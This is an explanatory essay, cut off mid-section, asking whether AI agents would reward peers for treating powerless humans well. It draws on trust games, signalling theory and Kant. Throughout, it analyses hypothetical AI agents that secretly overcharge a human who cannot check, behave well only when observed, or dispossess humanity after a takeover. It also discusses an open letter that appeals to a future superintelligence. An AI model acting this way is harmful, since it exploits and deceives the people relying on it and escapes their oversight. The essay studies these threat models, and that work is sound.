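# Would AI agents judge one another by how they treat humans?

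## The question, and what trust, signals and reputation mean

The waiter rule is folk advice that you can judge people's character by how they treat whoever is serving them. The American humorist Dave Barry wrote in 1998 that anyone who is pleasant to you and rude to the waiter is "not a nice person". Business executives have since used the rule to decide whom to hire and do business with. For *CEOs Say How You Treat a Waiter Can Predict a Lot*, published in *USA Today*, Jones (2006) interviewed chief executives about the rule, and all of them agreed with it. Ron Shaich of Panera Bread turned down a candidate for general counsel who had been sweet to him but "amazingly rude" to someone cleaning the tables. During a contract negotiation, Dave Gould of Witness Systems saw a waitress spill red wine on another chief executive, who put her at ease with a joke. So when the talks stalled a few days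 later, Gould trusted that executive to work things out.

The reasoning is presumably that politeness to a chief executive reveals very little, because nearly everyone is polite to someone who can hand out jobs and contracts. A waiter can't offer either, so a customer who is polite to the waiter probably isn't hoping for a reward. The executives suppose that whatever does make the customer polite carries over into other dealings.

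The same question arises for AI agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that someone has set up to take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money and handing work to other agents. One such agent might manage the savings of an old man who never reads his statements, so it could overcharge him without his ever knowing. Suppose a second agent is looking for a partner and finds out how the first one has treated him. Does that affect its choice? And if the first agent expects that it will, does it treat the old man better?

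### Actor, observer and powerless party

The agent that treats someone well or badly is the *actor*. The *observer* sees or hears about that treatment and decides whether to deal with the actor. The old man is the *powerless party*, someone who cannot reward the actor for good treatment or punish it for bad treatment.

Powerlessness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a given actor. A waiter can't fire a customer but can serve them slowly. Some powerless people also gain power later. Steve Odland, who ran Office Depot when Jones interviewed him, had once been a teenage waiter who spilled purple sorbet on a rich woman's white gown. An observer can also shift the balance by asking questions. Shaich regularly asks his assistant how job candidates treated her on the phone, which gives her power over them that they may not know about.

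A *peer* is another AI agent about as powerful as the actor, with which the actor might trade or cooperate. The observer is usually a peer. The observer wants to know the actor's *type*, a hidden disposition such as being trustworthy or exploitative toward those who rely on it. The observer can't see this directly, so it has to guess from the actor's conduct.

The awkward case for the waiter rule is the *selective agent*, which is reliably trustworthy toward peers but indifferent or hostile toward powerless parties. Bill Swanson, then head of Raytheon, whom Jones credits with the rule (Barry's version is older), warned against people with "a situational value system", who turn the charm on and off according to the status of the person they are with. That warning is useful to anyone whose status might fall, but a peer that expects to remain a peer has less to fear from such people. The Stanford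 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Nancy Nyquist Potter's distinction between full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone, and specific trustworthiness, which holds only within certain relationships. An observer choosing a business partner needs only specific trustworthiness, so how an agent treats the old man matters to the observer only if an agent that fails him is also more likely to fail a peer.

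### Why people who worry about human survival ask this

If an AI agent wrongs someone today, that person can complain, sue, cancel the subscription or switch the agent off. If AIs became much stronger than humans, people would lose those options, and humanity would be in roughly the old man's position. An AI might still treat humans well because it cared about them. If it didn't care, it would need another reason, and one possible reason is what other AIs would think of it.

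Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) make this case in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI. They assume that the AI neither loves nor hates humans and will probably find the letter before it has the power to destroy them. They give many reasons for restraint, including hidden traps, simulations and watching aliens, and one reason concerns trade. Other AIs might see killing humans and seizing their possessions as a breach of property rights, which would erode trust. Keeping humans alive could instead serve as "a powerful trust signal to prospective collaborators".

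A reader replied to the letter in the voice of an AI with no interest in humans, asking why other AIs would trust it less in its dealings with *them*. This is the obvious objection, and the letter's short passage on markets doesn't describe a mechanism that would answer it. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can describe one.

### Trust and reputation in two small games

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, trusting someone means making yourself vulnerable, because they may fail to do what you depend on them to do. Trust is an attitude of the one who trusts, and trustworthiness is a property of the one they rely on, so either can exist without the other. Heavy monitoring reduces the risk but also leaves less room for trust. Many philosophers think trust involves more than accepting this vulnerability. Annette Baier held that someone we trust can betray us, whereas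 an alarm clock can only disappoint us, because when we trust someone we rely on their goodwill. The simpler definition, without goodwill, is enough for an AI choosing a partner. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes this kind of trust as "voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another agent".

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, turned that exposure into a real-money game now known as the trust game. Two anonymous players each start with $10. The sender passes some amount *x* to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The receiver then returns any amount *y*, including nothing. The sender finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3*x* − *y*.

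If the sender passes all $10 and the receiver splits the resulting $30 evenly, the sender finishes with $15 and the receiver with $25. If the receiver keeps all $30, the sender finishes with nothing and the receiver with $40. A receiver who cares only about money and plays only once keeps it all. A sender who foresees this passes nothing, so each finishes with $10, for a total of $20 instead of the possible $40.

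People mostly don't play that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching page on the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and that senders sent $5.16 on average and got back about 50 cents less. But of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had sent. The sender's problem is that it can't tell which kind of receiver it has.

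Suppose a receiver either splits the $30 evenly or keeps it all, and let *p* be the chance of meeting one who splits it. Passing the whole $10 yields 15*p* dollars on average, and keeping it yields 10, so a sender who wants to maximise expected money should pass it only when *p* is above two thirds. Information about the receiver changes what the sender should do if it moves the sender's estimate of *p* across that threshold. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) mentions one source of such information, which biologists call eavesdropping. An animal or person eavesdrops by watching a potential partner deal with somebody else. Song sparrows, for example, come to distrust neighbours they have overheard being aggressive. The waiter rule is a form of eavesdropping in which the potential partner is dealing with somebody weak.

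Researchers now have language models play both roles in the trust game. Yan and colleagues compared 20 models' predictions of what receivers would return with data from human play, in which receivers return about 37 percent of what they get. The sender breaks even at a third, so at that rate trusting strangers earns a small profit on average. *GPT-4.1* came closest to the human pattern, and some newer models predicted lower returns. *Social Priors* (2026) makes the model the sender and varies whether the other player is a person, a user of AI assistants or another AI agent. It measures separately how much the model sends and how much it predicts it will get back. The two did not seem to change together, which is a reason to look at what an AI observer does with its money as well as what it predicts.

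The second game, the donation game, is simpler. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost *c* so that somebody else gains a larger benefit *b* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*). *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If both give, each gains *b* − *c*. If only one gives, the giver loses *c* and the other gains *b*. If neither gives, neither gains anything. One experiment with Swiss students set *c* at 2 Swiss francs and *b* at 4, so mutual giving left each player 2 francs better off. But whatever the other player did, giving left a player 2 francs poorer than not giving.

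Giving can survive where it would otherwise fail if other people observe it. In Schmid and colleagues' version, other members of the population watch the donor and update their opinion, and later donors act on that opinion. Milinski uses "reputation" to mean a score of this kind, which members of a group revise whenever they see a person deal with others or hear gossip about it.

### Three routes from humans to peers, and three questions about them

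Suppose the agent that manages the old man's savings is scrupulously honest with him. There are three ways this might earn it better treatment from other AIs.

The actor's treatment of the old man might reveal its character. The observer reasons that an exploitative agent would probably have taken the money, so it raises its estimate that the actor will return a fair share when the two of them do business. Economists call this sort of honesty a costly signal if a trustworthy agent usually gives up less by being honest than an exploitative one does. The observer can make this inference without rules or other onlookers, even if it never expects to meet a third AI. But if enough of the agents that cheat old men are reliable with other AIs, the observer can learn almost nothing from how the old man was treated.

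Alternatively, the honest dealing might count in a reputation system, as a gift does in the donation game. Agents help those with a record of helping others, a pattern known as indirect reciprocity, and an observer who follows it doesn't need a view about the actor's character. This would require a shared practice of marking agents down for harming humans, and it isn't clear why AIs would have one. In the experiment with Swiss students, every recipient was also a donor with francs to give or withhold, whereas a powerless party has nothing to give or withhold.

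Or the actor might be thinking about precedent. An AI that dispossesses the weak helps make doing so normal, and it may itself be the weak one when stronger systems come along. Chakrabarti (2025), who revised the open letter, makes a similar argument to the AI, saying that sparing its creators would help establish a norm and that agents it later creates might then be less likely to threaten it. Chakrabarti concedes in a footnote that such intuitions come from human conditions, like short lifetimes and similar minds, and will probably not apply to AIs without significant modification.

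These routes are easy to confuse. Miller and colleagues mix them within a few lines, where a "trust signal" is a claim about character, but the worry over property rights seems to be more about reputation or precedent. The confusion matters because evidence for one route often doesn't support another. For instance, proof that AIs carefully track one another's reputations would not show that harming humans affects those reputations.

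Whichever route applies, there are three questions to answer: whether treatment of the weak *predicts* treatment of peers, whether observers *use* it as evidence, and whether their using it *changes how actors behave*. The restaurant stories are mainly relevant to the second question, and they strongly suggest that human observers do use it. They provide almost no evidence on the first, because Shaich never found out what the candidate he rejected would have been like as general counsel, and Jones doesn't report whether Gould's trust turned out to be justified.

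Experiments can more cleanly separate observers' use of a record from its effect on behaviour. The Swiss students played under pseudonyms and knew that the recipient could not repay them directly. In seven groups out of eight, the people who received money had better giving records on average than those who didn't, so observers were using the records. In another study that Milinski describes, players contributed to a common pot under two names, only one of which would carry over into a later game where a good reputation could benefit them. They contributed much more under that name, so reputation affected their behaviour. In both studies, though, the people who stood to gain were fellow players of equal power, so neither tests the waiter rule.

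The answers can differ, since observers may rely on a cue that predicts nothing or ignore one that predicts well. Wide use of a cue can also make it less reliable. A job candidate who has heard of the waiter rule will be polite to the waiter regardless of character, though the waiter still benefits. For someone concerned with human survival, the effect on behaviour matters most, because an AI that spares humans only to look good to other AIs still spares them, at least while the others are watching.

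### Today's agents, and the humans who can still switch them off

AI observers that choose among partners already exist in simple forms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the options of an agent with a job to do. The agent can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, pass it to another agent it has come to trust, or risk giving it to an agent it doesn't know. The paper treats reputation as a public record of reliability and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets.

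In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), language models played a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. Once a teammate had proved reliable, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent, compared with versions of themselves that had no memory of earlier games. So some AI agents do base their trust on a partner's record. In that game, the record showed only whether the partner's answers were right, not how it treated anyone weaker.

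In 2026, people and companies own AI agents, train them and can shut them down. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public registry in which each agent is a digital token that its owner holds in a wallet and can transfer to someone else. By mid-May, the registry listed more than 170,000 agents, most of them placeholders. It also publishes reputation scores for the agents, which anyone can fake or ruin, typically for under six cents.

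Humans as a group therefore still have power over AI agents, which puts them closer to the chief executive at the table. Developers can retrain or delete an agent, so by the executives' own logic, its good behavior toward them reveals little. Individual humans are often in a weaker position. A stranger who gets a message from somebody else's agent, or the old man with his unread statements, may have almost no power over that agent. Even then, an owner or developer who learns that the agent has mistreated someone can step in, much as a restaurant manager can throw out a rude customer. Experiments on present-day agents can test how they treat people with very little power, but experimenters can only simulate a world in which no human has any.

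## When good treatment of the weak works as a costly signal

When Miller and colleagues tell a future AI that keeping humans alive would be a "trust signal", they borrow an idea that economists and biologists have worked on since the 1970s. Both groups wanted to explain what keeps signals honest. Employers want able workers and peahens want healthy mates, so less able workers and sickly peacocks also gain by looking good. If nothing stopped them from faking it, employers and peahens would have no reason to pay attention to the signal. An AI that plans to cheat its partners also gains by looking trustworthy.

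### Why cost alone proves nothing

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modeled how costly signals can work in the job market. In a simple version of his model, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling in this model teaches nobody anything useful, but a year of it costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1, because they find it harder. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to anyone without. Able workers get the schooling because it costs them 0.75 and earns them 1 more. The others don't, because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers therefore find that the people with schooling are worth 2, and nobody has a reason to do anything differently.

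Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. It is separating if different types behave differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types behave alike and the observer learns nothing. If half a year of schooling were enough to earn extra pay, everyone would get it, and employers would soon notice that these workers were no better than average. Employers would stop paying extra, workers would stop going to school, and everyone would earn the same wage.

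Biologists reached a similar idea. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train convinces peahens *because* it is a burden. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, quote his later slogan that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". But a burden alone isn't enough. If the train burdened a sickly peacock no more than a healthy one, a peahen would learn nothing from it, however heavy it was. Alan Grafen supplied the missing step in 1990 with a model in which honest displays evolve because each extra bit of display burdens low-quality males more than high-quality ones. Grafen thought this vindicated Zahavi. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes his conclusion that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap".

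Penn and Számadó think Grafen misread his own result. Honesty in his model depends on the difference in cost, and later theory showed that the costs honest signallers bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. Penn and Számadó describe an earlier model, by Magnus Enquist, in which two rivals for a resource can each announce at no cost that they are strong or weak. A weak animal that claims to be strong risks a fight with a strong one. If that risk outweighs what the bluff could win, weak animals tell the truth, and strong animals are believed without bearing any cost.

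Giving up a fortune to spare humans wouldn't by itself show that an AI is trustworthy, but sparing them might show it even if the AI gave up nothing. The observer needs to know whether an AI that cheats its partners would usually have had to give up more to spare humans than one that doesn't.

### Two conditions for a working signal

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) built a model similar to the waiter rule in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. First, an actor can help a third party at some loss to itself, or punish someone who was selfish toward a third party. Then an observer decides whether to accept the actor as a partner. Once trusted, each actor does what benefits it most, which is cooperating for trustworthy actors and cheating for exploitative ones.

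Each time, helping requires either a small sacrifice, worth less to the actor than a partnership, or a large one, worth more. An actor who helps to win a partner will therefore help only when the sacrifice is small. Whether helping works as a signal depends on how often each type of actor faces a small sacrifice.

Let *p* be the share of actors who are trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues then define two quantities (their letters have nothing to do with the *b* and *c* of the donation game):

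- *b* is *p* times what the observer gains by accepting a trustworthy partner.
- *c* is (1 − *p*) times what the observer loses by accepting an exploitative one.

An observer who accepts everybody expects to make *b* − *c*. Now suppose helping is cheap for a share *s* of trustworthy actors and a share *t* of exploitative ones. Accepting the helpers brings in *sb* − *tc*, which is positive if

*s* / *t* > *c* / *b*.

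The observer should also be right to turn away actors who don't help. Accepting them would bring in (1 − *s*)*b* − (1 − *t*)*c*, which is negative if

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *s*) > *b* / *c*.

The left-hand sides are likelihood ratios. *s*/*t* is how many times more likely a small cost is for a trustworthy actor than for an exploitative one, and the other ratio is how many times more likely a large cost is for an exploitative actor than for a trustworthy one. If both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium in which actors help when the cost is small and observers accept only those who help. Helping doesn't separate the two types perfectly, since some trustworthy actors face large costs and some exploitative ones face small costs.

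Jordan and colleagues find that this is the only stable equilibrium if *c* is also greater than *b*, which means an observer would turn down a random stranger. If *b* is greater, a second stable equilibrium exists in which observers accept everyone and nobody helps.

Suppose 40 percent of AI agents are trustworthy. An observer gains 5 by accepting a trustworthy agent and loses 5 by accepting an exploitative one, so it should accept an agent only if it is more than 50 percent confident that the agent is trustworthy. Then *b* is 2, *c* is 3, and *c*/*b* is 1.5. Suppose also that treating humans well requires little sacrifice from 80 percent of trustworthy agents and 20 percent of exploitative ones, a ratio of 4.

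Suppose 40 of 100 agents are trustworthy and 60 are exploitative, and that 32 of the trustworthy agents and 12 of the exploitative ones treat humans well. An observer who sees an agent treat humans well should raise its estimate that the agent is trustworthy from 40 percent to 32/44, or about 73 percent, and accept the agent. Only 8 of the other 56 agents are trustworthy, so after seeing mistreatment the observer should lower its estimate to about 14 percent. The observer gains an average of 1 per agent it meets if it accepts only those that treat humans well, and would lose an average of 1 if it accepted them all.

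If treating humans well is easy for 80 percent of both types, the ratio is 1 and the signal fails, even though kindness is as easy for the trustworthy agents as before. The observer's estimate stays at 40 percent whatever it sees, so the observer turns every agent away, and an agent that was kind only to win partners has no reason to continue.

### What happened when people played it

Jordan and colleagues also ran both stages as a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first stage, a Helper chose whether to share money with a Recipient, who made no decisions, and a Punisher could pay to punish a selfish Helper. The actor played the Helper, the Punisher, or both, depending on the condition. In the second stage, the observer learned what the actor had done and chose how much to send the actor in the trust game. The actors knew in advance that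 this would happen.

| | Only punishing possible | Both possible | Only helping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor–observer pairs | 397 | 393 | 409 |
| Actors who punished | 41% | 30% | |
| Extra that observers sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | |
| Extra that punishers returned | 8 points | about 0 | |
| Actors who helped | | 82% | 81% |
| Extra that observers sent to helpers | | 37 points | 39 points |
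| Extra that helpers returned | | 22 points | 25 points |

Differences are in percentage points, relative to actors who could have punished or helped but didn't. When helping was the only option, observers sent helpers 39 points more, and helpers returned 25 points more. So among these players, how someone treated a person who couldn't repay them predicted how they treated a partner, and observers used this information when deciding how much to send. The prediction held even though the actors knew they had an audience.

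Punishing also worked as a signal, but more weakly, and it lost nearly all its value when the actor could also have helped. An AI might punish by refusing business from another agent that had cheated the old man. If the AI has humans in its own care, an observer will probably learn more from how it treats them than from how strongly it condemns others.

Observers seem to have been generous to punishers mainly because they read punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, not because they thought punishers were likely to retaliate. In a follow-up experiment, Jordan and colleagues had some observers play a different second game, in which it paid to be generous to people who retaliate. Those observers sent punishers only 3 points more, compared with 16 in the trust game.

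The experiment is weaker evidence for the explanation than for the prediction. The experimenters did not vary how much helping cost the different types of player. Players brought their habits from ordinary life, as the paper acknowledges, and those habits might be correlated for reasons that have little to do with costs. The Recipients were also powerless only within the game, and were otherwise strangers much like the other players.

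### Cheap kindness and cheap cruelty

Most agents, most of the time, give up almost nothing by treating a human decently. Suppose 60 percent of agents are trustworthy and the rest are exploitative, and kindness is easy enough that 99 percent of the trustworthy agents and 90 percent of the exploitative ones treat humans well. Of 1,000 agents, 954 treat humans well, and 594 of those are trustworthy. An observer who sees an agent treat humans well should therefore raise its estimate that the agent is trustworthy from 60 percent to about 62, which is hardly worth the effort of looking. But only 6 of the 46 agents that mistreat humans are trustworthy, so an observer who sees mistreatment should lower its estimate to about 13 percent.

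This lopsidedness arises because the observer's estimates after looking, averaged over all the agents, must equal the 60 percent it started with. If nearly every agent acts kindly, seeing a kind act can raise the estimate only a little, while seeing a rare unkind act lowers it much more. People get little credit for not kicking dogs, for example, because most people don't kick them. The imbalance was milder in the experiment. Since 81 percent of the players helped, the 25-point gap means that helpers returned about 5 points more than the average player and non-helpers about 20 points less.

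This seems like good news for humans, because an AI that wants partners would gain little by being kind but lose a lot by being cruel. But with 60 percent of agents trustworthy and the same stakes of 5, *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, so an observer that knows nothing about an agent would accept it anyway. This is the case with two stable equilibria. In one, observers shun agents that mistreat humans. In the other, they accept everybody, and no agent makes even the small sacrifice of treating humans well for the sake of its reputation. Mistreatment is then so common that observers learn nothing from it and have no reason to start caring about it. The model alone doesn't determine which equilibrium a population of AIs would end up in.

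The asymmetry also reverses when sparing humans means giving up a lot. Powerful AIs might be able to take everything humans own, and forgoing that could mean giving up more than most partnerships are worth. Suppose sparing humans is cheap, in the model's sense, for only 10 percent of trustworthy agents and 2 percent of exploitative ones. Sparing them is then rare, and it raises an observer's estimate that an AI is trustworthy from 60 percent to about 88. But nearly every AI would dispossess them, so doing so lowers the estimate only to about 58 percent, and the observer still accepts the AI. The condition for turning such agents away fails because 0.98/0.90 is about 1.1, which is below the *b*/*c* of 1.5.

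| Trustworthy agents | Kindness is cheap for this share of trustworthy agents | And this share of exploitative agents | Estimate after kindness | Estimate after mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 99% | 90% | 62% | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 88% | 58% |

Observers might hold petty cruelty against an AI more than the takeover of a whole economy. A peer that sees an AI cheat an old man out of a few dollars can infer that it will mistreat people for very little gain. Taking over an economy is weaker evidence of this, because the gain is large enough that it might tempt even an AI that would resist smaller ones.

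### When observers have something better to go on

Punishing lost its value as a signal in the experiment because observers had better evidence. How an agent treats humans could lose its value as a signal to other AIs in the same way, if they can see how the agent has treated its peers.

In the earlier population, 40 percent of agents are trustworthy, and kindness to humans requires little sacrifice from 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the rest. Suppose observers can also see whether an agent has dealt fairly with other AIs, which requires little sacrifice from 95 percent of trustworthy agents and 5 percent of exploitative ones. If the two sacrifices vary independently within each type, an agent that has a good record toward peers but mistreats humans has a 76 percent probability of being trustworthy. For an agent that has a bad record toward peers but is kind to humans, the probability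 is about 12 percent. An observer that needs a probability of 50 percent therefore accepts only the first agent, and it would make the same decision from the peer records alone.

In Jordan and colleagues' model of helping and punishing, if the better signal is good enough that the weaker one never changes an observer's decision, the only stable equilibrium is one in which observers ignore the weaker signal and actors stop sending it. The same could happen to good treatment of humans if AIs' records of dealing with each other are the better signal. That would be a serious problem for humans, since the AIs with the most to offer each other might also have the longest records. An AI would have more reason to look at how another AI has treated humans when it was choosing among strangers or couldn't rely on the records. Records are unreliable in Xiong and colleagues' registry, for example, because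 anyone can fake an agent's reputation there for a few cents.

### What happens when exploiters catch on

Once observers reward kindness to humans, exploitative agents have a reason to imitate it. The model already includes some imitation, since 12 of the 44 kind agents in the first example are exploitative. But whether kindness is a small sacrifice depends on what a partnership is worth, so if partnerships become more valuable, more exploitative agents will find it worthwhile to be kind to humans first.

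In that example, the signal survives as long as kindness takes little sacrifice from fewer than about 53 percent of exploitative agents. Just below that threshold, half of the agents that act kindly are exploitative, so observers gain almost nothing from the signal. Humans, however, do best at this point, because about 64 percent of agents treat them well instead of 44 percent. Imitation therefore benefits humans until the share rises slightly above the threshold. Observers then stop accepting kind agents as partners, and every agent that was kind in order to attract partners can stop being kind.

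Observers might respond by demanding better treatment of humans, as Spence's employers could by demanding more schooling. If every agent had learned not to steal from humans, observers could check whether an agent went out of its way to help them, which would presumably be harder to fake profitably. Penn and Számadó note that biologists expect deception to drive arms races of this sort between signallers and receivers, though the receivers won't necessarily win.

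### Kindness that nobody was supposed to see

An observer can also look for conduct that the actor expected to stay hidden. Suppose that without an audience, 60 percent of trustworthy agents would still treat a human well, but only 5 percent of exploitative ones would. Discovering that an agent had done so should raise an observer's estimate that it is trustworthy from 40 percent to about 89 percent, compared with 73 percent for kindness in front of an audience. Such conduct is *diagnostic*, meaning that it is likelier from one type than from the other, although it isn't strictly a signal because the actor isn't trying to show anything. Shaich was looking for this kind of evidence when he asked his assistant how candidates had treated her on the phone. The test only works if the actor doesn't expect it, and an AI that expects others to go through its records later may never consider itself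 unobserved.

Observers also care about how someone decides to be kind. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) points out that people are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and suspicious of one who first asks how long it is. The paper explains this with the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives an envelope containing the amount she could gain by cheating in that round. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or cheats. The second player sees both choices and either continues the relationship or ends it.

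Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 per round and there is a 90 percent chance of another round, so a lasting partnership is worth 10. The temptation in the envelope is usually 2, but one time in ten it is 50. If the first player cheats, the second player loses 20. A first player who opens every envelope will cooperate when it contains 2 and cheat when it contains 50, because 50 is more than the partnership is worth. The second player then gains 1 in nine rounds out of ten and loses 20 in the other, for an average loss of 1.1, so it is better to walk away from anyone who looks.

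If the second player does walk away from anyone who looks, the first player might as well cheat whenever she looks, which earns her 6.8 on average, compared with 10 if she never looks. She is better off not knowing how much she could gain by cheating, because not knowing lets the other player trust her. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for players who meet only once.

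In these terms, an agent that checks whether the old man reads his statements before deciding what to charge him has opened the envelope. Even if it then charges him fairly, a peer has learned that its honesty depends on whether he reads them. Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a politician who supports gay marriage only once it becomes popular. They argue that women's rights activists will distrust him too, even if he has always been on their side, because he would presumably drop them as well if doing so ever benefited him. The AI peer is in the same position as the activists, because the agent hasn't mistreated it but it has seen how the agent decides whether to be honest.

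They trace the intuition to the biologist Robert Trivers, who wrote in 1971 that we should distrust people who make amends out of calculation. Such a person may cheat later when circumstances favor cheating, for example because "the cheated individual is unlikely to survive". Humans facing much stronger AIs would be in that position.

In the envelope game, a player needn't always mind that a partner looks at the temptation before deciding whether to cooperate. If the temptation never exceeds the value of the partnership, the partner will cooperate anyway, and if cheating does little harm, an occasional lapse is tolerable. Two AIs that depend heavily on each other's trade might keep doing business even though each knows the other would betray humans for a large enough gain.

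The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments in which players could cooperate without finding out exactly what it would cost them, or without spending long thinking about the cost. Players did this more often when others could see how they decided. Those who did it were more trustworthy than players who calculated and then cooperated, and observers expected them to be. But FORRT's entry for the study in an atlas of replications lists only one replication attempt, in 2024, which failed. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating, and another in which players cooperated more with someone who had been generous when apparently nobody could repay it. These studies suggest that observers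 care, but it is less clear that people who don't hesitate deserve the extra trust.

The argument also assumes that nobody can secretly look in the envelope. People who work out what they would lose by doing a good deed take longer, ask questions and sometimes blush or stammer. An AI might do the same calculation in a fraction of a second and give no outward sign.

### What could make sparing humans cheaper for a trustworthy AI

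Any of this can help humans against AIs that don't need them only if sparing humans, on balance, benefits AIs that are trustworthy toward peers more than it benefits AIs that aren't. This might happen in several ways, most of which have a problem.

Jordan and colleagues offer two reasons why trustworthy people should sacrifice less when they punish selfishness. First, people who protect a victim may get something back from the victim or from an institution that rewards cooperation, and the forces that make honesty benefit trustworthy people should also make these returns larger for them. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation. Neither reason applies very well to how AIs treat humans. A powerless human can't return the favour, so the reward would have to come from an institution that cares about humans, and if AIs had such an institution, humans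 would already be much safer. Having many allies helps an AI that confronts a bully, but it doesn't reduce what an AI gives up by leaving humans the land they live on.

Perhaps the benefits of signalling, rather than the costs, differ between trustworthy and exploitative AIs. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the example of a hungry chick, which gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be worth the effort only for the hungry chick. A trustworthy AI might similarly gain more from having partners. But in a single round of the trust game, the exploitative AI gains more. If the sender passes all $10, a receiver who splits the money gains $15 and one who keeps it gains $30. If sparing humans cost $20, only the exploitative AI would find it worth doing, and an observer would be right to avoid AIs that are kind to humans.

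Repeated dealings can fix this. If senders drop anyone who cheats them, the exploitative AI gets its $30 once, while the trustworthy one has earned $45 after three rounds. Sparing humans at a cost of $40 would then be profitable only for the trustworthy AI, even if it cared nothing for humans and valued their land exactly as much as the other AI did. This is probably the most promising version of the argument for an AI that is indifferent to humans. It requires long partnerships and AIs that can reliably identify and drop a cheat.

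However, it doesn't explain why the $40 should go to humans. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models patience as the hidden type. Patient people are more likely to pay for a public project now and to repay trust later, so observers can judge them by whether they contribute. The project's benefit to the public doesn't appear in any of the equilibrium conditions, so the results hold even if the contribution helps nobody. An AI could therefore prove its patience by burning the $40, or by giving it to the peer it hoped to work with, which the peer would surely prefer.

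Sparing humans might also signal wealth rather than good intentions. *Cooperating to show that you care* distinguishes signals of intent from signals of ability, and mentions that rich people may use philanthropy to advertise their wealth. An AI with the resources of several solar systems would give up little by leaving the Earth to humans. Another AI that saw it do so could conclude that it was rich, which is useful to know but is no reason to trust it.

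A disposition that covers both humans and peers would tie the signal to humans in particular. An AI that didn't want to take things from those who rely on it would lose nothing it valued by sparing humans, whereas an exploitative AI would give up everything it could have taken.

A weaker form of this is habit. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people often behave as though their reputation were at stake without checking whether it is, because checking takes effort and looks bad. In anonymous experiments with 6,076 participants, people paid to punish selfishness more often if they had had no chance to share money themselves, which is when punishing would have helped their reputations most had anyone been watching. An AI with a general habit of fair dealing might likewise extend it to humans without considering whether it had to. But working out who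 matters takes much less effort for an AI than for a person, so an AI has less need of such habits. And a selective agent has scruples about peers but none about humans, so it gives up as much by sparing humans as any exploiter would.

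## How people read the treatment of the weak, and how often they are right

Immanuel Kant doubted that people could be cruel to the weak and stay decent to everyone else. In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Kant thought the man did the dog no wrong but damaged the humanity he ought to show other people. *Question 1 (Kant)* (Bhagratee, 2024) quotes a translation in which Kant says that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men" and that we can "judge the heart of a man" by how he treats animals.

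These are two different claims. "Becomes hard" is the causal claim that cruelty to dogs makes a man crueller to people. "Judge the heart" means that his cruelty to dogs is evidence of his character, which could be true even if the cruelty didn't change him. If a violent childhood made him cruel to both dogs and people, an observer could learn about him from how he treats dogs, although sparing them wouldn't have made him any kinder. An AI choosing a partner only needs the evidence. The causal claim matters more to anyone trying to keep that partner trustworthy.

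Kant seems to have kept the causal claim. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, warns that the lectures survive only as students' notes, which Kant never authorised. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which he published himself, Kant wrote that cruelty to animals dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering" and so wears away a disposition that helps people treat each other well. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, argues that Kant also thought such cruelty breached a duty to oneself, regardless of its effects. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German bioethics centre, illustrates the causal claim with William Hogarth's prints of 1751, in which Tom Nero starts by tormenting animals and is eventually hanged for murder. According to the page, this argument was the basis of early animal protection laws.

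### The man who beat up his girlfriend's cat

In 2009 John Thain, the former chief executive of Merrill Lynch, became notorious for spending $28,000 of the company's money on office curtains while it was cutting thousands of jobs. His yearly pay of $83.1 million had caused much less anger. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, suspected that people cared less about the cost of the curtains than about what the purchase revealed about Thain.

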